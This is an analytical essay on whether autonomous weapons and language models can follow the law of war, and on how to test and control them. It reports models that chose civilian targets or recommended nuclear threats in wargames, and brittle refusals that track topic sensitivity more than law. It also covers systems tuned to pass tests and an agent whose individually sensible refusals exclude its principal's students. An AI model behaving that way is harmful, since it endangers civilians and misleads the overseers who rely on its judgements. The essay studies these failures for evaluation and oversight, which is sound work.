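Software can choose between ways of attacking the same target without a common unit for military advantage and civilian deaths. If two release points would destroy the same convoy, the military advantage is the same, so the program only has to compare the civilian deaths expected from each. The governor's search does this, and could well do it better than a hurried officer. But if the least harmful option would still kill civilians, the program has to weigh those deaths against the military advantage, and it has no common unit for doing so.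 Commanders don't have one either, but they can be made to defend their judgement afterwards.

### Training instead of writing

With training, developers don't have to write every rule. They can show a system thousands of lawful and unlawful attacks and adjust it until its answers match the lawyers'. With language models, they can also use written principles. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) summarises a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model drafts answers, criticises and revises them against a written "constitution", and is then trained further on the improved versions. The constitution can use the word "reasonable" without defining it, and the model will apply it based on the enormous amount of human writing it has processed.

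The American military has bought language models mostly for planning, analysis and advice, not for steering munitions. But these models are the most thoroughly tested example of training norms into a machine rather than programming them in.

Mavi and colleagues tested whether models refuse unlawful requests, as a soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order. They gave eight models 322 short prompts based on the ICRC's 161 rules of customary law, including one on how to disguise combatants as civilians. Refusal rates ranged from 88.8% for Mistral Large to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-4o at 98.8%. Many refusals included no explanation. OpenAI's o3-mini explained its refusals in under 8% of cases. Adding a general instruction about humanitarian and human-rights law raised that only to 32%, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanation rate from 25% to 98%.

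*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) treats these results as encouraging but calls the models' ability to refuse "brittle". Mavi and colleagues themselves found that prompts with technical language or requests for code exposed weaknesses. The prompts also openly asked for violations, which made the test easier. Soldiers seldom receive orders that are openly criminal. "Attack the military trucks" is a lawful order, but carrying it out against a crew with their hands up would be a crime.

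Drinkall's experiment came closer to that situation. In each simulation, one model controlled six fictional countries in an air war for 14 turns. Each turn, every country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which included strikes on five purely civilian targets such as a refugee camp. No prompt asked for a violation, but GPT-4o chose at least one civilian target in about a third of its 30 simulations, LLaMA 3.1 in two thirds and Gemini 2.5 in one sixth. A model that had refused nearly every open request for a war crime sometimes chose one from a list. The average harm score of the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

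Strikes on civilian targets were rare as a share of all actions. Six countries could take 252 actions in a simulation, and GPT-4o averaged 1.5 such strikes. But a low rate would hardly excuse an air force that bombed one hospital per war. Drinkall also concedes that the models may have been more aggressive because half the available actions were attacks.

### Harder cases and better models

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios taken from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model had to write a plan as the commander on the spot. A panel of three language models graded the plans using checklists that three experts in military law had written from the legal principles.

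| Model | Complied with the law | Refused the task | Named the relevant legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% | 28.7% |
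| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% | 25.4% |

The models that listed more of the legal limits also broke fewer of them, which suggests that most violations happened because the model failed to identify a limit, not because it overrode one. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Prompting models to reason in writing before answering raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average.

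Refusals were a poor guide to compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied less. All three commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, even though the violence in them was much the same. Refusals seem to have depended more on how sensitive the topic was than on what the law forbids.

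Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total. That figure depends on the experts' checklist for proportionality, which gave the graders a kind of formula that the law does not provide. Three of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, also served as graders. On 27 scenarios that human experts also graded, these three models agreed with the experts in 85% to 93% of cases, so their errors could be as large as the gaps between the best models.

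Even the best score is low for a weapon. If a system complies 92% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 57% chance of committing at least one violation in ten opportunities. Developers have since released stronger models, and scores on this test will probably rise, but that may not hold for models small enough to fit inside a munition. The three small models tested ran on a gaming laptop and usually took 17 to 31 seconds per decision. Compressing them to save memory made them comply much less often, with Llama-3.2-3B falling from 31% compliance to 7.5%.

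Li and colleagues also removed or falsified parts of the scenarios, but they report how this affected the plans' tactical quality, not their legality. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 with full information, 0.74 with 40% of it missing, and 0.48 when 40% of it was contradictory. Models generally did not become more cautious or ask for clarification, whereas a good sergeant would at least ask. The models often picked one of the conflicting reports or relied on whatever information remained, such as troop numbers.

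### Models in a crisis

Rules of engagement are also meant to stop soldiers from provoking a larger war, so a model's tendency to escalate matters. In wargames published in 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most language models escalated, in rare cases as far as nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues later put 151 scenarios to eight models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Recommendations to actually use them made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

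The models' inconsistency is more troubling than their average answers. Jensen and colleagues gave each model every prompt five times, at a setting that allows random variation. Only 43% of the escalation prompts produced the same answer all five times, and 24% produced a mix of nuclear and non-nuclear answers. The benchmark has no correct answers because experts disagree about such crises, but an adviser who both recommends and advises against a nuclear threat in the same situation is not following a norm about nuclear threats.

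Some influences on the answers were legitimate, and others are hard to judge. The models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and in a smaller sample a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis, with escalation measured on a scale where 1,000 meant strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, while Claude's was about 850 in both. A deadline is a reason to decide sooner, but it is much less clear that it justifies going to the brink of nuclear war.

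### Fixed limits around a trained system

Lawyers can read a written rule, challenge it, and have its wording changed, for example if the ban on attacks near cultural landmarks would also protect an enemy headquarters in a museum. But written rules fail abruptly in cases their authors did not foresee, and trained models cope better with such cases. Claude Opus 4.6 named nine tenths of the legal limits that applied in the 136 scenarios, although nobody had written rules for those scenarios into it.

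When a model learns norms from examples, nobody can read what it has learned. Schieman argues that a system trained only on lawful attacks would learn at best "something closely resembling" the law that targeting civilians is always forbidden. He sees a vast moral difference between banning attacks on civilians outright and banning them other things being equal. The two bans give the same results until some other consideration is strong enough to override the weaker one. In Drinkall's simulations, models usually but not always spared civilian targets, which is what one would expect from the weaker ban.

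Engineers can combine the two approaches by letting a trained system propose attacks and a governor veto them. The governor was designed as a "bolt-on" component, so it can be added to most kinds of software. The combination works well for limits that simple instruments can check, such as the edge of the mission area, the time, the number of strikes, or the position of a hospital on a map. The trained system's reasoning could not change these limits. The combination works less well for surrender, because the governor would have to rely on trained perception software to detect raised hands, and inspectors could not examine the basis for that software's reports as they could examine the governor's rule.

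Engineers could also reverse the roles and have a fixed target profile propose attacks that a trained system can only block. The trained system might recognise the surrendering crew, the stretcher or the civilian lorry even if nobody had listed all the signs. If it blocked an attack by mistake, the army would lose a target, but the mistake would not itself kill anybody. An enemy would certainly try to exploit the system with fake surrenders, though the law also forbids those. This arrangement seems the most promising for the village road, though it does not help if the trained system misses the raised hands.

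Using a trained system also shifts some of the work of setting norms from armies to companies. Military lawyers can write a governor's prohibitions themselves, but whoever chooses the examples and principles for a trained system influences how it will treat a surrendering crew. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, warn that states may come to rely too heavily on industry as they try to make military AI "lawful by design".

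### Does the machine have to understand?

The philosopher George Lucas thinks many people in this debate expect too much of machines. In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, Lucas (2013) writes, "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical." He wants them to be safe, reliable, and programmed to follow the law and the rules of engagement. Under what he calls the Arkin test, a machine must do at least as well as people performing similar tasks in similar circumstances. If engineers can't build such a machine, he thinks they should hold off until they can. He also argues that replacing a pilot with demonstrably reliable software does not by itself make a lawful mission unlawful.

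Lucas's position can be tested, which is a great advantage. But the experiments on language models so far don't provide the comparison he asks for. Drinkall acknowledges having no human results to compare with the models', as do Jensen and colleagues. Human officers might score above or below 92% on Li and colleagues' scenarios.

*The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a personal essay on the ICRC's blog, argues that letting a machine select people to kill crosses a moral line, and that talk of "acceptable risk" can obscure what people are deciding. No test result could answer this objection, because someone who holds this view would still object if the munition spared every crew that surrendered. Lucas would reply that the crew are better off with the reliable machine.

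A more practical objection is that soldiers follow norms that go beyond the law. Arkin and colleagues' later project gives the example of child soldiers. A soldier may lawfully shoot a child who is attacking, but many soldiers would look desperately for another way. Lucas can partly meet this objection because his standard includes the rules of engagement, which a commander can use to forbid attacks on children. But someone has to think of that rule beforehand, and the weapon has to tell a child from an adult.

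Lucas is right that the munition does not have to understand why killing a surrendering crew is wrong, just as a lock can keep people out without understanding property. But to be reliable, it has to respond to the crew's raised hands, including in cases nobody tested. A munition that ignores trucks with cold engines could pass the Arkin test without ever detecting a surrender.

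## How could anyone show that the right reasons govern the machine?

To catch a munition that spares surrendering crews only because their engines are cold, testers need to define clearly what it means for a decision to depend on a reason. Much of the work on this starts from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018). *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* aims to turn "meaningful human control" into requirements that engineers can design for, beginning with a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

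### Tracking and tracing

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. The process behind the action has to respond to reasons, so that a strong reason against the action would usually have stopped it. The process also has to be the person's own. People with severe agoraphobia may accept that they ought to go out and help somebody in the street, and still stay indoors, so their reasons do not govern what they do. Victims of brainwashing may respond to reasons very well, but through a process that somebody else installed.

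Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which soldiers and commanders act, and adapt both requirements to that process. Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them. Their tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it.

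They make tracking precise with an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A tennis fan watches Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final, goes to make coffee, comes back to see Federer win and switches off the television. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, which Federer had also won. Federer then wins this year's final too. The fan's belief that Federer won this year is true and well supported, but the fan would have believed it even if Federer had lost, so Nozick would not call it knowledge. Similarly, software that reports no children at a target tracks the facts only if it would have reported children if any had been there. The weapon's behaviour must then change as the human reasons require.

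Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. The munition that ignores cold engines is like a humidity gauge used as a thermometer in a town where hot days have always been damp, so nobody would notice the fault until the first dry heatwave.

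Tracing concerns the people involved. We trace a drunk driver's crash back to the decision to drink before driving, even though the driver may have been incapable of responsible decisions at the moment of the crash. With weapons, many people make the relevant decisions, and tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly what a weapon cannot do but think its use is the commander's business, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. No single person has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility. An army could look for such a gap before a launch by asking the commander what the munition would do if a crew surrendered with the engine running.

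Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to turn the two conditions into properties that engineers can work with. They used self-driving cars and hiring software as examples, but the properties carry over to the munition above the village road:

- The developers define where the munition can work and also where it morally ought to, which might exclude a road in daily civilian use.
- The commander and the software have compatible pictures of the situation, so that "military truck" means the same thing to both.
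- Nobody carries more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the munition would justify.
- Each thing the munition does links back to a decision by somebody who knows they are morally responsible for it.

Umbrello (2021), in *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, connects this kind of design work to the control that armies already exercise when they plan operations. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines driving data with questionnaires to measure how meaningful drivers' control of partly automated cars is. This work is useful to designers, but a reviewer who has to approve or reject a munition still needs a test that the munition can fail.

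### Whose reasons should the weapon track?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons belong to human beings, who may be legislators or designers as well as operators. They accept the uncomfortable consequence that a war crime can be under meaningful human control. If a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the law, the weapon satisfies both conditions, because it does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame. Passing a tracking test is therefore evidence of lawful behaviour only if the testers take the reasons from the law.

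A commander's desire for revenge may motivate an attack without justifying it, so Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that a system should track the reasons that really count for or against an action. But he points out that some moral theories hold that such reasons are the same for everybody. A crew's surrender would then be a reason for everyone not to shoot, and a munition that responded to it would not be tracking any particular person's reasons. Tracking therefore could not help to settle who is responsible.

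Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, answer that many of people's reasons for acting come from their roles. Their example is a research-group leader who lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. She has a duty to make time for her students because she supervises them. They concede that this answer works only where somebody holds such a role. This limit matters little in an army, where everyone has a role and most of the duties are written down.

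Testers still need to know what happens when the reasons conflict. Say the commander has ordered the munition to attack every military truck, the law forbids attacking crew members who have their hands up, and the designers, worried about bad publicity, have quietly trained the munition to avoid anything near a building. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* says that whose reasons count is largely for society to decide, and that nobody should standardise the answer once and for all. For soldiers, much of this has already been decided. The law overrides the order, so the munition must spare the crew. If the rules of engagement are stricter than the law, the stricter rule applies. The designers' caution doesn't count unless the army adopts it. Until then it is an undisclosed fault, even if it saves lives, because the commander is planning with a false idea of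 what the munition will do.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a counterfactual test, testers show the munition an army truck with its crew standing beside it, arms at their sides, and then the same scene with the crew's hands raised. The munition's decision should change when the hands are raised, but not when the testers repaint the truck from green to sand.

An invented example shows how much an ordinary test can miss. A test set has 1,000 scenes. In 990 of them, the munition should attack a truck with its engine running. In the other 10, the crew have switched the engine off and raised their hands in surrender, so the munition should hold its fire. The testers build two variants of each surrender scene. In one, the crew lower their hands, which makes the truck a target again. In the other, their hands stay up but the engine is running, so the munition should still hold its fire. To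 pass a pair, a munition has to get both the original and the variant right.

| Munition | Correct in 1,000 scenes | Pairs passed when the hands change | Pairs passed when the engine changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores surrender | 99.0% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Ignores trucks with cold engines | 100% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Responds to raised hands, with some errors | 98.5% | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

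The munition that ignores surrender attacks every target. It is completely predictable and right 99% of the time, but it would kill all ten surrendering crews. The second munition holds its fire when an engine is cold, and it has a perfect score because engines in the test set were cold exactly when crews surrendered. The third misses one surrender and needlessly holds its fire 14 times, which gives it the worst score. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would reject the third munition, even though it is the only one that responds to surrender.

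If the same scene can produce different decisions, testers have to run each version many times and compare probabilities. They might run each version 100 times, varying the dust, camera shake and glare. If the munition attacks 95 times with the hands down and 3 times with the hands up, the difference of 92 percentage points shows that raised hands strongly affect its decision. Testers must separately judge whether the 3% is acceptable, because a munition whose attack rate fell from 95% to 40% would also be responding to surrender but would still attack two surrendering crews in five. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that probabilistic systems can satisfy the tracking condition, but somebody has to decide how reliable the response must be.

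Showing that an irrelevant feature has no effect takes more work. If the munition attacks green trucks 95% of the time, 100 runs of each colour could show a gap of six percentage points by chance. To estimate the effect of paint to within one point, testers would need more than 3,600 runs of each colour, which is practical in simulation but not with real trucks. Where the software produces a score, testers can save effort by comparing scores as well as decisions. A score that falls from 0.99 to 0.91 when the paint changes is a warning, even if the munition would attack in both cases.

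### A trial with a cyclist

In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on AI models that interpret images and recommend what a self-driving car should do. In the test, the car is stuck behind a cyclist on a narrow road where double solid lines forbid overtaking. Most of the driving experts the researchers relied on recommended overtaking anyway when it was safe.

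Three versions of GPT-4.1 did not choose to overtake in any of their 30 runs when the prompt left out the experts' considerations. The researchers then added 13 of these considerations, including safety, legality, efficiency and comfort, with instructions on how to weigh them. The largest model then overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when it also had to reason step by step. The smallest model, without step-by-step reasoning, still never overtook. The written reasons therefore influenced some of the models, but the experiment cannot show which reasons made the difference because the researchers always supplied all 13 together.

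Next they tested only the largest model, always with an oncoming car, and varied five other things in every combination. They ran each combination 30 times, for 3,600 runs in total. They then fitted a statistical model to the results to estimate the effect of each change on its own.

| Situation | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Starting point: collision in 1.7 seconds, nobody behind, 12 seconds spent following the cyclist | 12.4% |
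| Collision in 8.5 seconds instead | 74.3% |
| Another car waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds spent following the cyclist | 11.9% |
| Written explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The gap to the oncoming car mattered more than any other fact about the road, as it should. A passenger in a hurry made the model less likely to overtake, which surprised the researchers. The time spent behind the cyclist made no clear difference, although one supposed reason for overtaking is that cyclists dislike having a car behind them for long.

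The limit on the explanation's length had the largest effect, although it is unrelated to road conditions. In one scene with an oncoming car, the model overtook in 28 of 30 runs with no length limit, and in none when it had to be brief. The likely cause is that short answers leave less room for reasoning. This is not reassuring, because a car in traffic would need the short answers, which took under six seconds to generate, while the long ones took nearly 20. The models are old, and newer ones may do better. But an ordinary driving test would probably not have varied the length of the explanation, so it would have missed this effect.

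The written explanations would not have revealed it either. Suryana and colleagues checked 360 of them and found an acknowledgment in every one that overtaking was illegal, whatever the decision.

### What the pairs leave out

Testers can only vary features they think of. Two scenes that differ only in whether the engine is warm would expose a munition that ignores cold engines, but somebody has to suspect the engine first. A munition's response can also depend on a combination of features. One that responds to raised hands by day but not at dusk would pass every pair of scenes staged at noon. Twenty yes-or-no features allow only 20 single changes to a scene, but they can be combined into over a million different scenes.

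Testers cannot be certain beforehand which features are irrelevant. Baum and colleagues draw on the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who holds that a feature that counts for an action in one case can count against it in another. A truck's paint is irrelevant if it changes from green to sand, but highly relevant if it changes to white with a red cross. A soldier with raised hands may be pulling a camouflage net over the truck, and soldiers also surrender lying down or with a scarf on a stick. A convincing set of pairs therefore needs to include soldiers who raise their hands for other reasons and soldiers who surrender in other ways, or the testers may approve a munition that detects only raised hands.

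Pairs that could really occur are also hard to make. People who raise their arms to surrender also drop their rifles, move away from the truck and turn to face the enemy, so a scene in which only the arms move may not resemble anything the munition will encounter. If an artist edits the arms in a photograph, the software may respond to traces of the editing. Suryana and colleagues had a mild form of this problem when they changed the time to collision in the text of the prompt but left the picture of the oncoming car the same. Actors on a range are more realistic, but they tend to raise their hands the way the instructor showed them.

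Developers can also tune a system to the test. If they know that inspectors will vary hands and engines, they can train the munition on thousands of such pairs. It may then learn to recognise surrender, or only to recognise pairs of that type. Before their main experiment, Suryana and colleagues picked the model and prompt that agreed best with the experts. This is reasonable for research, but a manufacturer who did the same would be choosing the version that looked best. Independent testers would have to write new pairs for every review and keep them secret.

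Finally, each pair concerns a single decision, but some failures show up only over many. In Baum and colleagues' example, the AI agent declines meetings for the research-group leader, each time for a sensible reason. By the end of the week, most of the people it has turned away are her students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She would never have approved of this pattern, but no single refusal would have revealed it. A munition might similarly make twenty strikes that are each defensible but together cut a village off from its only hospital. Testers would have to compare whole missions to catch that.

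### Proving what the rules will do

Engineers can do better than sampling for the part of a system that consists of written rules. The computer scientists Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues have worked for years on formally verifying software agents, which means proving mathematically that a program always has a given property. Their agents store statements about the world, called "beliefs", along with goals and plans. A program called a model checker works through every combination of beliefs that could reach the agent and every choice the agent could then make, and reports any path that violates the property.

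For the munition, the rule might be that if the agent believes the crew has surrendered, it never chooses to attack. With 20 yes-or-no beliefs there are again about a million combinations. Physical trials could not cover them all, but a computer can check every one, although the number doubles with each belief that engineers add. In a 2016 paper on ethical choices, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied the method to an agent that ranks its plans according to an ethical policy. They proved that the agent picks the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs.

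Like the ethical governor, the agent depends on its perception software, and the proof doesn't show whether the agent's beliefs are true. It also doesn't show whether the rule was the right one, which the lawyers have to judge.

Such a proof does narrow the search for faults. If the agent provably never attacks a crew that it believes has surrendered, then every attack on a surrendering crew must result from a missed surrender or from hardware that fails to carry out the agent's decision. As long as the hardware works, P(attack | surrender) ≤ P(no belief in surrender | surrender). If tests show that the perception software misses 2% of surrenders, the munition will attack at most 2% of surrendering crews, so testers can spend nearly all their effort on that one figure. A veto such as the ethical governor would suit this method because it already consists of explicit rules. A neural network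 that goes straight from image to attack has no list of beliefs for the checker to work through.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside such a network. In a well-known example, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also use, a program distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues had built in this fault on purpose. They showed a sample of the program's answers to 27 graduate students, and 10 of them trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each picture influenced the answer, only 3 did. A similar map of what influences the munition's decisions could reveal that it relies on engines, even if no tester had thought to vary them. The main appeal of interpretability is that it might identify the features that the counterfactual test needs to vary.

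But the maps can mislead. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced much of what a network had learned with random numbers and found that some popular kinds of map barely changed. Such maps cannot be showing what the network learned. They may look convincing simply because they pick out the edges of objects, which people also find important.

Researchers can also intervene in the network. They find a pattern of internal activity that accompanies raised hands, suppress it, and see whether the munition now attacks. This counterfactual test is stronger evidence than a map. However, the pattern may also represent something else, such as any vertical shape beside a vehicle, or another part of the network may do the same job when the weather changes.

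As of late 2026, nobody can fully explain how a large network reaches its decisions. Researchers have had more success with partial tools, including some that translate internal activity into readable text, but the translations can be wrong, so somebody has to check them. A network small enough for a munition has fewer parts, but still far too many to examine one by one. For now, a reviewer should use interpretability to find suspicious features and then test those features with paired tests. If the reviewer finds no suspicious features, that is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

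### Could UNIDIR's scenarios become shared tests?

If every state writes its own pairs, the same weapon could pass in one country and fail in another. The obvious candidate for a common set is the catalogue by Persi Paoli and colleagues, which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) first announced as a "field manual". According to *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026), it contains 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and UNIDIR is planning a digital version.

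One scenario resembles the village road. Alpha's forces want to destroy a supply convoy from Beta before it passes a canal bridge and reaches a more populated area. The convoy includes two military trucks, two armoured vehicles and an unknown number of commercial ones. One commercial vehicle carries special munitions or air-defence parts, but nobody knows which, and civilian traffic is using the same road. The scenario has seven variables, including the quality of the intelligence, the number of civilians and the weather. Each has a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version, which gives 2,187 combinations. The scenario also includes questions for lawyers and engineers, such as whether the weapon can detect people who are hors de combat, what data it uses, and whether its programming then stops it from attacking them.

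Users start from a baseline scenario and change one or more variables, much as in a counterfactual test. But these variables mostly affect how hard the task is. Cloud cover, for example, makes a surrender harder to see without changing what the law requires. Testers would have to add pairs of scenarios that differ in a legally relevant fact, and turn the written descriptions into images, heat readings and radar returns that a weapon can process. They would also need to split up variables that change several things at once. Anyone can download the scenarios, and developers could train on them, so the actual test scenes would have to stay secret.

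The larger obstacle is that Persi Paoli and colleagues' catalogue leaves every legal conclusion to its users. It also leaves gaps for each state to fill with its own weapons, doctrine and rules of engagement, so two states could work through the convoy scenario, reach different results and both be right by their own rules. This makes sense for a tool meant to get governments talking, and it might be why governments with very different views can use it. But it means the catalogue could supply a common setting for tests, not yet a common standard for passing them.

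### When the experts disagree

A counterfactual test needs somebody to judge whether the decision should change. That is easy for raised hands, since no competent lawyer would dispute the answer, but it may be impossible for proportionality. In *Unreliable Protection*, an experiment published in 2020, Daniel Statman and colleagues asked military officers and experts in the law and ethics of war about hypothetical attacks, and found little agreement on how much harm to civilians was too much. Persi Paoli and colleagues add that many disputes about how the law applies to autonomous weapons are old disputes about the law itself, which the weapons have made more pressing.

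Majority opinion is a poor basis for the answer key. In the trial with the cyclist, most of the experts would have crossed the double line and their view set the key, so a model that obeyed the traffic law scored zero. The experts may have been right about the cyclist, but an army cannot penalize a weapon for obeying the law of war just because most of its officers would have broken it.

Before using a panel of lawyers as the standard, testers should measure how much more often the lawyers agree than they would by chance. If two lawyers each approve 90% of proposed strikes, they will agree on about 82% of cases even if their decisions are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 88%, that is only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. An 88% match between a weapon and one of the lawyers should be corrected for chance in the same way.

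One lawyer might accept two civilian deaths for the destruction of a fuel convoy and another might accept ten, but neither could defend a weapon that became more likely to attack as the expected deaths rose. Testers can keep the convoy the same, raise the expected deaths from zero to two, five, ten and twenty, and check that the probability of an attack never goes up. They can also vary the military advantage, the certainty of the identification and the time available for another look, one at a time, and check that the probability never moves in the wrong direction. These tests can detect a weapon that has no coherent limit for attacking, but they cannot show that a weapon's limit is in the right place.

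When the panel splits eleven to nine, testers cannot mark either answer wrong. A state could have the weapon hold fire in all such cases, or it could choose one reading of the law and test against that, as it already chooses the rules its soldiers follow. Publishing the choice would let lawyers elsewhere object before the weapon entered service. If the state left the choice to whoever labelled the training images, the choice might be made without anyone realizing it.

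## Does human control supply the norms the machine lacks?

If twenty lawyers split eleven to nine over a proposed strike, the army can leave the decision to an officer instead of settling it in the munition's software. Officers already make such judgements without an agreed right answer. Many governments and campaigners would have people apply all the norms. People would decide where the munition flies, what it attacks and when it stops, so it would not have to recognise a surrender. Engineers would then have less to prove about the machine, but somebody would have to check that people can carry out these tasks.

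### What control consists of

There are dozens of competing lists of what meaningful human control requires. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, merged the proposals that states, campaigners and scholars had made between 2013 and 2021 into five elements, in the order in which a commander comes to them:

1. **Awareness.** The commander knows how the weapon works, what is in the area, and how the weapon will react to it, including to enemy tricks.
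2. **Weaponeering.** This is the military's word for matching a weapon to a target. The commander decides whether to use this weapon at all.
3. **Context control.** The commander narrows the mission by restricting the targets, the area and the time. An operator may also keep a radio link to the weapon, to watch it and call off attacks.
4. **Prediction.** The commander can foresee the likely results, including harm to civilians.
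5. **Accountability.** If something unlawful happens, investigators can connect it to what the commander knew and chose.

The elements depend on one another. A commander who barely understands the software can compensate by setting very tight limits, such as using the weapon only over an empty stretch of sea. Kwik treats prediction as the goal that awareness and context control serve, rather than as a separate task for the commander.

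Human control does not remove the need for prediction. A commander who lets a munition fly over a village road for an hour is still predicting that nothing will go badly wrong there in that time.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to serve three purposes. It should stop malfunctions before they become attacks on civilians, secure accountability so that the law can hold somebody responsible, and ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives, including those of enemy soldiers. Having a person in control does not automatically achieve all three, since an operator with two seconds to veto an attack gives a court somebody to hold responsible but hardly protects anyone.

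Amoroso and Tamburrini then adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the program does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing in choosing the target | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | Watches and can call it off |
| 5 | Selects and attacks | Sets the mission beforehand |

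They would require level 1 or 2 for every weapon unless states agreed on an exception. Level 4 might be enough for a base's defences against incoming rockets, and level 3 for a desert without civilians, though a person would still have to check whether anyone was hors de combat. They rule out level 5, the level at which the munition over the village road operates.

The Dutch government has taken the more permissive view that commanders can exercise meaningful control while they plan an attack. The American directive on autonomous weapons is compatible with this view. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that the plan may be out of date by the time a loitering weapon finds a target. Kwik's framework leaves open whether control requires a live link to the weapon, because Kwik found the sources too divided on the question.

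Britain's Brimstone missile gives some support to the stricter side. An early version searched for targets by itself inside an area that the aircrew had set. The Royal Air Force wanted to use the missile in Afghanistan, but the rules of engagement there did not allow this kind of search, so in 2007 it urgently ordered a change that let a person mark the target with a laser.

### What limits achieve over the village road

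Suppose civilian lorries of the same make as the army's travel the road at random, three an hour on average. The chance that at least one appears within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−3*t*), which is 95% for an hour and 39% for ten minutes. A ten-minute mission also relies on fresher intelligence. But six consecutive missions of this length bring the chance back to 95%, unless somebody checks the road before each launch.

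Other limits protect different people, and states have discussed most of them in Geneva.

| Limit | What it achieves | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tanks, not trucks | Spares the lorry and the truck with the wounded | An attack on a tank crew with their hands up |
| Stay half a kilometre from the road | Spares the traffic on it | An attack on a crew that surrenders in a field |
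| Fly for ten minutes | Fewer chance encounters | An attack on a crew that surrendered a minute ago |
| Make one strike at most | Caps the harm | The one strike hitting the wrong vehicle |
| Ask an operator to approve | Lets a person notice raised hands | An attack on wounded soldiers whom the camera cannot show |

Apart from the operator's approval, these limits keep the munition out of situations in which it would need a norm, rather than giving it one. That is enough for the lorry driver, but soldiers who surrender still depend on an operator who recognises the surrender and has time to stop the attack.

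Tight limits also make a weapon less useful to the army. A munition that flies for ten minutes, avoids roads and attacks only tanks will often find no target, and it may not be recoverable. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) reports flight times of 15 minutes to six hours and ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres for a selection of loitering munitions designed for use against people. Commanders can set limits well below a weapon's capabilities, but they will be under pressure not to.

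### Deciding in advance

Some machines act too fast for anyone to supervise, and others sit idle for so many weeks that their supervisors stop paying attention. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders do their thinking beforehand and record it in an "advance control directive". This is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would refuse, in case they later can't speak for themselves.

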